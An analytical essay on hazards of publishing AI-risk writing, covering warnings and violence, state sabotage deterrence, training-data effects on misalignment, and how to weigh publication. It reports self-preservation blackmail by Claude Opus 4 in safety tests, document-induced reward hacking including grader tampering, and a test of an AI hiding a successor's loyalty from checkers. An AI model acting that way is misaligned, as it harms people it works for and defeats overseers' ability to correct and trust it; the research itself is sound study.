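Some people argue that dire warnings encourage violence. If a handful of companies are about to kill everyone, stopping them looks like self-defence, which most people think can justify force. Expected value also seems to favour an attack, since a one-in-a-million chance of preventing eight billion deaths would save 8,000 lives on average. On this view, people who issue such warnings give their readers a reason for violence even if they condemn it.

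The calculation leaves out the chance that an attack would make a catastrophe more likely. If that chance were two in a million, the attack would cause 8,000 deaths on average instead of preventing them. There are good reasons to expect this chance to be larger than the chance that the attack would prevent a catastrophe. Killing or frightening one executive would not stop the company, because somebody else would take over, and it would not slow the company's rivals. It would also make peaceful critics look dangerous, make governments less willing to listen to them, and give companies an excuse for more secrecy. Nobody could calculate these chances to within one in a million, so the argument for violence only appears precise.

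Campaigners and researchers who warn of extinction generally reject violence, partly because they think it is wrong and partly for practical reasons. Most want laws or international agreements, which depend on public trust. The practical reasons may not convince a reader who believes that extinction is months away and that politics has already failed. Such a reader might prefer a hopeless attack to doing nothing. A warning that describes something useful people can still do is therefore probably safer than one that offers only despair, even if both give the same probability of disaster.

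Another reply is that a true warning isn't incitement. American law treats speech as incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce immediate lawless action and it is likely to do so. A scientist who publishes an estimate of a 20% chance of extinction meets neither condition. This is a good argument against punishing the scientist, but the estimate could still be hazardous. Information can cause harm that nobody intended, and the person who spread it may have done nothing wrong.

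Defenders of open warnings can also point out that hardly anyone responds to them with violence. If ten million people took the warnings seriously and one of them threw a firebomb, withholding the warnings would have deprived millions of people of them to deter one person, who might well have heard the same thing from an AI company. The low rate is less reassuring to people whose names and addresses are on an attacker's list. It is also a poor guide to the future, because others may copy a widely reported attack, especially if the attacker asks them to.

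On present evidence, the risk of violence is a reason to write warnings carefully and to protect the people they might make into targets. One attack, by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic, is far too little evidence to justify silence about a danger that could affect everyone.

### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

States are better able than individuals to stop an AI project by force, so the practical objections to violence apply to them less strongly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted that states would try to do so. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

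They reasoned that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, might be able to develop weapons that no rival could resist, or even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would have good reason to fear both outcomes and couldn't rely on a promise that the system was for peaceful use, so they would threaten to sabotage the project. They would start with covert interference and cyberattacks and move on, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres.

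The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects others to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, none has much reason to make one. To keep the situation stable, the paper recommends that states agree on how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let each other see what they are doing.

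Deterrence depends partly on publication, because a threat can't deter a rival that hasn't heard of it, just as a blackmailer can't extort money from someone who doesn't know about the threat. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety, the threat of intervention could be enough by itself to deter a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise describes a world in which states avoid provocative projects just because they expect sabotage, though this would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to disrupt it.

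### How the prediction could deter an attack or cause one

A simple calculation shows why the same publication could have either effect. Suppose a government believes there is a probability p that a rival's AI project will end in its own defeat or destruction, which it counts as a loss L. Sabotage would prevent this with probability q, and would have an expected cost C, including the risk of war. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if

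p × q × L > C

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a government a loss of 100, sabotage would have a 50% chance of preventing it, and carrying out the sabotage would cause the government a loss of 10. The government will attack if it thinks the probability of catastrophe is above 20%. If its officials put that probability at 10% and then read a persuasive paper that raises their estimate to 30%, the expected benefit of sabotage rises from 5 to 15, and attacking becomes the better choice.

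The rival may anticipate this and abandon the project, in which case the paper has prevented an attack. But if the rival hasn't read the paper, or thinks the government is bluffing, the attack goes ahead. The same belief makes the threat credible and makes a government willing to carry it out, so it's hard to produce the first effect without the second.

Publication can also reduce C. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that international norms should become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If this argument persuaded enough people, a government that attacked a data centre would face less outrage. Halving C to 5 in the example would lower the threshold from 20% to 10%. A lower threshold would strengthen deterrence, but it would also allow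 a smaller error in an intelligence report to start a conflict.

These things can happen even if the prediction is wrong. A government could start a war by attacking a project that was years from superintelligence or would never have reached it.

### What critics of the paper answer

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, accept that the dangers are real but doubt that deterrence would contain them. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it isn't clear which step should provoke an attack. A rival might miss the decisive step or fail to understand it. Sabotage could also fail, since a company can rebuild a data centre or train its models elsewhere.

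They also think the saboteur itself could be deterred. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that accepting American superiority was less dangerous than attacking an American project. In the calculation above, C would be too high for the threat of sabotage to be credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a recognisable line. They would draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anybody had time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. As evidence, they point out that no state has taken down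 the American power grid, even though nobody knows precisely what response that would bring.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a different objection. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop, especially if the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats would still make the state spend money on protection, and that rivals could escalate gradually to show how seriously they took the matter. That is a fair argument that threats could slow a project, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a state that expects only a delay may keep going.

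Rehman and colleagues also warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but blame the race for superintelligence, not their proposals. They argue that states would think of sabotage without the paper, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and many American analysts understand the stakes. If so, the paper adds little to the danger, and its advice on avoiding misunderstandings is almost entirely beneficial. But that also makes it harder to credit the paper with deterring anyone, since officials who already expected sabotage wouldn't need a paper to deter them.

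Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that governments see it this way. They note that states currently regard training an AI system as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous, and they doubt that one paper will change that. They also couldn't tell whether the paper was predicting sabotage or recommending it. A commenter who wrote as one of the paper's contributors conceded that it could have been clearer. He said it predicts that states can cripple rival projects and would have reasons to, and recommends that they keep those projects vulnerable.

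Foreign officials may read the paper, and their response could depend on whether they take it as a forecast or as advice. A Chinese analyst who takes it as a forecast may advise caution, but one who takes it as advice from well-connected Americans may conclude that the United States is preparing to attack, and recommend hiding China's data centres or attacking first.

Concealing and protecting AI projects could undo the deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, ballistic missiles would be the only credible threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy that leads in this direction by strengthening the projects, making them harder for rivals to understand, and promising massive retaliation for any attack. A public warning about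 sabotage gives a state an obvious reason to adopt this strategy.

No government has publicly said that the paper changed its plans, so the effect of publishing it is still debatable. There is a stronger case for publishing the advice on communication and inspection than for publishing the claim that an attack would be justified. A government can use advice on avoiding misunderstandings even if it rejects the rest of the paper, whereas the claim is useful mainly to a government that already wants to attack.

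### Harms that depend on truth and harms that depend on belief

Misuse depends largely on the information being true, but most of the harms that involve threats and force do not.

| Possible harm | Must the claim be true? | Who must believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal extorts money by threatening an AI catastrophe | No, a bluff can work | The target |
| A future AI punishes people who ignored its threat | Yes | The people it threatens, before it exists |
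| A reader suffers nightmares or despair | No | The reader |
| Someone attacks an AI developer | No | The attacker |
| A state sabotages a rival's project | No | The state that attacks |

Only one harm in the table requires the claim to be true, and most commentators consider that harm impossible. A false warning could cause the others just as easily, without protecting anyone. An author who worries about those harms should therefore check the claim with particular care and state its uncertainty plainly, since a reader who learns that the danger is possible but far from certain has less reason to pay, panic or attack.

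## What happens when AI systems are trained on accounts of AI risk

Language models learn from enormous collections of public text, including research papers about misaligned AI, news reports about those papers, and many novels and films in which a computer turns on its owners. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis holds that a model may come to behave like the AI systems described in its training data. If it is right, anyone who publishes an account of how AI could go wrong adds slightly to the danger, even if no criminal, investor or general ever reads it.

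The AI safety researcher Alex Turner set out the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He wanted AI companies to test for the effect and act quickly if they found it.

### How a model might learn the part

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of general text. Midtraining continues this with a smaller, selected set of documents. Post-training then teaches the model how to behave, for instance by rewarding helpful answers and penalising dangerous ones.

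A model that has only been pretrained has no settled character and can continue almost any text. If a prompt casts it as an AI assistant that someone plans to shut down, it predicts what such an assistant would do next, based on how AI systems behave in its training text. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a version of this in which the model acts as a stock figure from its training text would.

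Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model plays a helpful character 70% of the time and a rogue one 30% of the time. When someone threatens to shut it down, the rogue resorts to blackmail nine times in ten, and the helpful character once in fifty. The overall rate of blackmail is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284

or about 28%. If developers added enough stories about well-behaved AI to cut the rogue's share to 10%, the rate would fall to about 11%. Post-training could cut it much further in ordinary conversations, which it covers thoroughly, but might leave the rogue's share at 30% in situations that look nothing like a conversation.

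Text about AI safety can also teach a model facts, including how developers test for misbehaviour, and an already misaligned model could use these facts to pass the tests. Self-fulfilling misalignment is instead a change in disposition, which would make the model more likely to misbehave. The main experiments so far have measured disposition.

### Training on documents about reward hacking

An AI system "hacks" its reward when it gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by tampering with the test that grades its code. In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which gives preliminary results on whether training a model on descriptions of this behaviour makes it more likely to hack its rewards. They used a language model to write two sets of documents, one describing a world in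 which Claude often hacks its rewards and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set contained an example of a reward hack. Both used the relevant technical terms about equally often, so a difference between models trained on them would probably come from what the documents claimed about Claude, and not just from their subject.

The researchers trained several Anthropic models on one set or the other and then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In one task, the model had to write a highly persuasive review of a phone, and could do so by playing down the phone's reported faults. The table shows how often two of the models hacked their rewards.

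| Model | No added documents | "Claude often hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

One model, labelled L, showed no increase, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Serious cheating remained very rare. When Haiku had a chance to overwrite the function that graded its code, the version trained on the first set tried to in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version trained on neither set.

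Realistic post-training removed the added tampering and nearly all of the added deception. Weaker effects sometimes survived, including a slight increase in reward hacking on the ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues also took models that post-training had made very unlikely to reason about rewards and trained them in a toy setting that rewarded cheating. Models originally trained on the "often hacks" documents came to reason about rewards substantially more than the others. Post-training may therefore suppress a tendency that later training can bring back, although one toy setting is weak evidence for this.

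These results are hard to apply to real publications because the experiment used so much text. The "often hacks" set contained 149.9 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 1,100 books of 100,000 words each, all making the same point about one named model, and the researchers trained on the set three times. Most of the change had happened by about 59 million tokens, but even that is some 440 books, far more than a small group of specialists could write about one danger.

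### Training models from scratch on good and bad examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, whereas Hu and colleagues had started with pretrained models. Each of the four had 6.9 billion parameters, and only the text about AI varied between them. One learned from about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly from the web. Another learned from this text after the researchers had used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

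The researchers then gave the models questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI system has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the system's own goals and hide this from the people who check. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used another 1,503, based on a textbook, to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

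| Text used for training | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Bad examples had a much smaller effect, even with an average of 2,780 documents about each situation. They raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on the questions they covered and did not raise them on the held-out questions. Ordinary web text may already contain so many depictions of rogue AI that adding more makes little difference. That would fit with the improvement from removing AI discussion, but nobody has shown that it is the explanation.

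After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of training, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training.

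These numbers are much better evidence that good examples help than that warnings do harm. The 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, as much text as more than 40,000 reports of 100,000 words each, had a small and inconsistent effect. The filtered model comes closer to showing that existing text does harm, but the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI and fiction about hostile non-human minds, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing safety research.

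The tests were also simple. A two-answer question measures which answer a small model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may be weak evidence of what a large model would do while working alone for several days. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Whether the effect survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples and another on the same amount of the bad ones, and left a third copy as it was. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, but left out safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

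The copies ranked in the expected order on the two-answer questions from Tice and colleagues, though the gaps were smaller, and the order mostly disappeared on realistic tests. In conversation, both copies trained on the documents behaved at least as well as the one that wasn't. The copy trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on good ones in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, but worse in a blackmail test. When the copies worked as agents, in tests that included secret rule-breaking and impossible programming tasks, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

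OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that both sets of documents may have made misbehaviour more noticeable to the models, so that later training could discourage it more efficiently. It acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that earlier training might have had a more lasting effect. It also didn't check whether the documents had made the models better at recognising tests.

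*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) shows how easily later training can change what a model has learned from documents. The experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or it can hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. Then they trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

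The researchers then repeated the last stage but changed 164 of the samples, or 2%, so that they favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

If habits learned from accounts of misaligned AI are equally fragile, a little corrective training could undo them, however many such accounts are published. But a few rewarded instances of cheating might also cancel the effect of uplifting documents meant to make models safe. Baines and colleagues relied mainly on this one invented setting, usually ran each experiment only once, and didn't use text about rogue AI. They also expect that the leading companies have better methods than the published ones.

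OpenAI's results fit the view of the AI Futures Project, whose AI takeover scenario had prompted complaints that describing a takeover could cause one. The group considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and thinks post-training matters much more.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has suggested the problem could become far worse. Present models can think of themselves as chatbots, which plenty of text describes as harmless. A model that came to see itself as a superhuman AI would have much more sinister examples to follow. None of the experiments above used such a model.

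### Claude's blackmail and the stories about evil AI

In 2025 safety tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at a fictional company. The model found messages suggesting that an executive was about to take it offline and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair. Across variations of the test in which someone threatened the model's goals or existence, it used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

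A year later, Anthropic announced on X that it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*). The company added that its post-training at the time had made the problem neither worse nor better. Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then "Maybe me too" (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*). The economist Tyler Cowen wrote more generally that the social return to a positive view of the world has never been higher (Marginal Revolution, 2026, *Self-fulfilling misalignment?*).

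The research behind the announcement supports a narrower claim. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, some other part of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the last, because the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't cover situations where the model could use tools such as email.

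They give several pieces of evidence:

- In a related test, the model sabotaged research much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI.
- Training on invented stories about admirable AI systems reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.
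- Misbehaviour fell as the later stages of training went on, so those stages were probably not the cause.

This is fairly good evidence that pretraining mattered, but only indirect evidence that stories of evil AI did, because Kutasov and colleagues don't report removing those stories, retraining the model, and checking whether the blackmail stopped. They write that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction.

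Good stories could have helped even if bad stories hadn't caused the problem. The team's most efficient remedy was to train Claude on about three million tokens of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These conversations included no stories about AI, yet misbehaviour in the tests almost vanished.

The behaviour could also have come from text about people, since people commit blackmail and try to stay alive in much ordinary writing. An earlier analysis looked for the training texts that most influenced a model when it said it would prefer to keep running. The most influential was a script about a disobedient computer called Hal 9000, which seems to support Anthropic's view. But the second was a story about an exhausted man waiting for a snake to bite him, which has nothing to do with AI.

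*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that the research seems only vaguely related to the claim in the announcement. ("Hyperstition" means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it into existence.) Some people defended Anthropic by arguing that the behaviour must have come from pretraining, since nobody had taught it to the model later. That is probably right, but pretraining text contains much more than stories about evil machines.

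### Why fiction can have the same effect

The possible effect on a model doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The kind of machine Anthropic blames appears mostly in science fiction, and Hu and colleagues increased reward hacking with documents about a fictional Claude. An accurate report and a thriller could influence a model in the same way if both show an AI assistant deceiving its developers.

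Bostrom's template hazard, a pattern that others can copy, is the closest of his six modes to this case. However, he excluded false information, so his definition could cover a research paper on how models resist shutdown but not a film script with the same plot. That distinction doesn't help someone choosing text to train a model on.

Authors therefore can't reduce this risk by checking their facts more carefully. How they portray AI may matter more. Many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues used described an AI system that considers doing something harmful, explains why it shouldn't, and does the right thing. A safety researcher could sometimes write this way, for instance when proposing how a system should respond to a threat of shutdown. But the researcher can't rewrite an account of a real failure so that it ends well, because it would then be false.

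Adding a note that AI systems don't normally behave like this isn't enough either. Baines and colleagues cite a finding that models can fail to learn negations, so a model might learn the description without the "don't".

### Whether authors should keep new risk models private

The results from Hu and colleagues soon led to a proposal to keep some accounts of AI risk off the public internet. Anyone who thought of a new way for AI to cause harm would tell only the people well placed to prevent it, to keep the description out of training sets.

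Supporters of keeping some discussion of AI risk private thought most discussion could stay public, partly because the experiments had needed so much text and post-training had removed so much of the effect. The documents in which Claude never cheats had also made Claude cheat less, so public writing might do some good. But the supporters thought authors should consider keeping a threat private if nobody had discussed it publicly, only a specialist would notice it, or it would be exceptionally horrible. They accepted that this would make it harder for outside researchers to contribute.

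The exception for new threats partly answers the objection about quantity. One more paper about AI systems that deceive their developers makes almost no difference to what a model learns, because thousands of people have already written about them, but the only paper to describe a threat provides nearly everything the model learns about it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a few documents about an obscure threat can change a model's behaviour. On present evidence, a single paper seems unlikely to do so, since thousands of bad examples per question had no effect on the held-out questions that Tice and colleagues asked.

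Turner advised the opposite, which was to change how AI is trained and leave human conversation alone. He didn't want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, and he doubted that enough people would ever censor themselves to make a difference in a training set of trillions of tokens.

Turner added this advice to his post only after Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project, asked for a disclaimer. Kokotajlo expected some people to use the hypothesis as an easy way to dismiss anyone who warned about AI. Musk's joke about Yudkowsky a year later came fairly close to that. Turner at first thought the disclaimer was too defensive, and he didn't accept everything Kokotajlo wanted it to say. He thought public discussion would do real harm if the effect turned out to be strong and most developers did nothing about it.

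Persuading a few dozen developers to choose their training text carefully, as Turner advises, is much easier than persuading everyone who writes about AI to be discreet. But a careful developer protects only its own models, and a careless one can still collect the same text from the internet and train on it unfiltered. Authors therefore have more reason to withhold a new idea if they expect careless developers to build the most dangerous systems.

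Martin Randall considered three possible worlds in a comment on the post and argued that it was hard to see how writing about misaligned AI could have been a mistake.

| The world | Was it a mistake to write about misaligned AI? |
|---|---|
| Training on unfiltered human text almost never makes AI misaligned | No, the risk was negligible, though the writing was a waste of time |
| Training on unfiltered human text can make AI misaligned | No, because developers need to know this, and nobody can tell them without discussing misaligned AI |
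| Human text is safe except for the text about misaligned AI | Yes, because without that text the problem wouldn't exist |

He argued that even in the last world, the mistake has already happened. Once *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out, unfiltered human text included a story about a murderous computer, so developers again needed to know that unfiltered text was dangerous.

This is a good reply to people who blame the whole problem on those who warn about it. It is less convincing as a guide to whether to publish something new, because the effect of text is probably a matter of degree. If one film makes a model slightly worse, 10,000 essays could make it worse still. Developers could also remove the film from their training text, but new essays with unfamiliar plots might be harder to catch. But the argument is too hard on the writers in the first world. AI could also become misaligned for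 reasons unrelated to the text it was trained on, such as training that rewards cheating. Warnings would then be useful even if human text were perfectly safe.

### What developers and authors can do about it

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove text about AI before training | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% in the models of Tice and colleagues | The model knows less about AI risk |
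| Add text about well-behaved AI | They fell from 45% to 9% in the same study, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in the tests of Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI found little benefit in realistic tests |
| Improve post-training | It removed the worst effects in the experiments of Hu and colleagues | It can fail in situations it doesn't cover |
| Stop crawlers from collecting the text | None | Copies get through, and some crawlers ignore requests |

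Of the measures developers can take, adding good text and improving post-training have the best evidence, and developers can do both. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the text during only the last tenth of training, so a developer doesn't have to restart training to use it. Their models lost two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability. The researchers consider this loss minor, though a company competing for customers might disagree.

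Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree about added text because Anthropic followed its documents with safety training, which seemed to reinforce them, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's explained the reasons for good behaviour and described Claude's own character, while OpenAI's were invented scenarios about other AI systems. Each company also used its own tests, so neither result refutes the other.

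Post-training works best when developers know what to train against. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model improved faster on the blackmail tests and similar ones when the harmful chat requests in its training included descriptions of tools, even though it had no use for the tools. This is an argument for telling developers about a new threat even if the author tells nobody else.

Authors can try to keep their writing out of training sets. They can use a file on their website to ask crawlers (programs that collect text) to stay away, limit how fast anyone can download pages, or show a post only to people who have logged in. They can also include a "canary string", a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers find and exclude the document. None of these is foolproof, since readers quote and repost text. The file and the canary string also work only with companies that choose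 to honour them, which are probably the companies most likely to handle the text carefully anyway.

Filtering is the most direct remedy, but it has the most serious drawbacks. A model that had learned nothing about AI risk would give poor advice to an official who asked about it. It would also be less useful to safety researchers, many of whom hope that AI systems will help them align more powerful ones. If a developer asked it to monitor another AI system, it might miss signs of misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues note that their filtered model saw few or no examples of AI systems making difficult decisions, and they suspect that models learn more from seeing an AI system make the right choice than from never seeing the choice at all. They would still consider filtering out especially harmful material.

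Some critics of filtering add that a sufficiently capable system would realise for itself that deception was possible. Turner thought this missed his point, which was to avoid strengthening a model's inclination to deceive. He wasn't trying to hide the existence of deception from it, any more than a developer who trains a model mostly on mathematics is trying to hide the existence of computer programming.

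Developers could train a model without accounts of AI risk, test whether it was safe, and teach it about AI risk only if it passed. They would have to trust their tests, and the later teaching could still make the model unsafe, but they could at least watch for changes as they taught it.

Another approach keeps the accounts of misaligned AI but tries to confine their influence. In 2026 Edward James Young and his co-authors trained a large model, Nemotron 120B, on invented documents about AI systems that can be misaligned only in a special "quarantine" mode, switched on by a newly invented marker. They report that this made misalignment generalise selectively, so a model could know how AI goes wrong without treating that as its normal way of behaving. The approach might also concentrate a model's worst behaviour in the quarantine mode, making all of it available at once to anyone who found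 a way to switch that mode on.

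## How to weigh a decision to publish, and who should make it

An author who has found a new way for AI to cause a catastrophe has to decide whether to tell the public. A simple calculation can help the author judge the consequences of publishing, but it doesn't settle whether the author should decide alone.

### Expected harm with and without publication

For deliberate misuse, the calculation in its simplest form is

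expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success) × damage

The author estimates the expected harm twice, once assuming the account stays private and once assuming it is published. In an invented example, there is a 0.10% chance each year that somebody attempts a certain attack, an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and success would kill a million people. Publication draws attention to the attack and raises the chance of an attempt to 0.12%, but it also helps defenders reduce the chance of success.

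| | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.10% | 50% | 500 |
| Published, and defenders gain a lot | 0.12% | 30% | 360 |
| Published, and defenders gain a little | 0.12% | 45% | 540 |

Expected harm falls by 28% if defenders gain a lot and rises by 8% if they gain only a little. It stays the same if the chance of success is about 42%, since 0.12% × 42% is about 0.10% × 50%.

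The million deaths appear on both sides of this comparison, so all that matters is the proportional change in the chance of an attempt and in the chance that it succeeds. If publication makes an attempt 20% more likely, defenders have to cut the chance of success by at least a sixth to offset this, and if it makes an attempt twice as likely, they have to cut that chance by at least half. So an author can sometimes judge whether publication would make a catastrophe more or less likely without knowing how likely it was to begin with.

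The size of the possible damage matters when an author weighs misuse against benefits such as faster research. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares two findings. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which suggested that someone might modify smallpox to escape its vaccine. In 2013 another team reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin. The worst outcome of the mousepox work would threaten civilisation, while the toxin would more likely become a new weapon of terror, so Lewis and colleagues think publishing the mousepox work may have required stronger reasons.

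Many models of AI risk also describe accidents, which need a separate term in the calculation. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year that an AI system escapes its developers' control and kills a million people, which adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. If publication cut that chance by a tenth, it would save 200 lives a year on average, far more than the 40 extra deaths from misuse in the last row of the table. Races, threats and effects on training data would also need their own terms, and hardly anybody could estimate them with confidence.

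### Which numbers are estimates and which are guesses

The chance of success is probably the easiest input to estimate, at least when a team can test an attack before and after defenders respond to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine security experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, how often each would try, and the damage) than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a guess at the number of attackers has no such limit.

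The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. In two of the nine scenarios, the results suggested that the AI systems of the time reduced expected harm. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures had. A similar distortion could reverse a decision to publish if that decision depends on telling a 28% fall from an 8% rise. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a review of the field, calls attempts to put numbers on AI risk "nascent and diverse".

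These studies estimate how much AI adds to the danger, not how much a publication adds. In a real case, estimating a rise like the one from 0.10% to 0.12% would be almost pure guesswork. Al-Zawahiri's message is rare evidence that warnings prompted an attempt, and nobody can count the people who read a warning and did nothing. Analysts can use past cases to estimate the damage from fraud, but they have no past cases for a harm that has never happened.

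The sum still helps people find out where they disagree. Two colleagues may find that they agree about the attackers and differ only about whether the big AI companies would fix the weakness, in which case they can ask the companies.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Several people often hold the same dangerous information, and any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a group will act too often, even if all its members are unselfish and their judgements are right on average. The member who thinks most highly of acting decides for everyone, and that person has probably overestimated its value. The curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the prize.

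Suppose publishing an account has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes if the estimate comes out above zero, which takes an error greater than 1, and the chance of that is 16%. If five people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

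1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup> = 0.58

or 58%. With twenty people, it is 97%. An account with a true value of −2 is safer, because one person would publish it only about 2% of the time, but among twenty people somebody still would 37% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss two cases from the history of nuclear weapons. By the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed this secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. In the other case, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's own bomb project. He later decided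 he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether either disclosure was a mistake.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They suggest three ways to do this.

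The members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning. This often helps, but they may still disagree, and they may not know who else has the information. When the information itself is the hazard, discussing it also spreads it.

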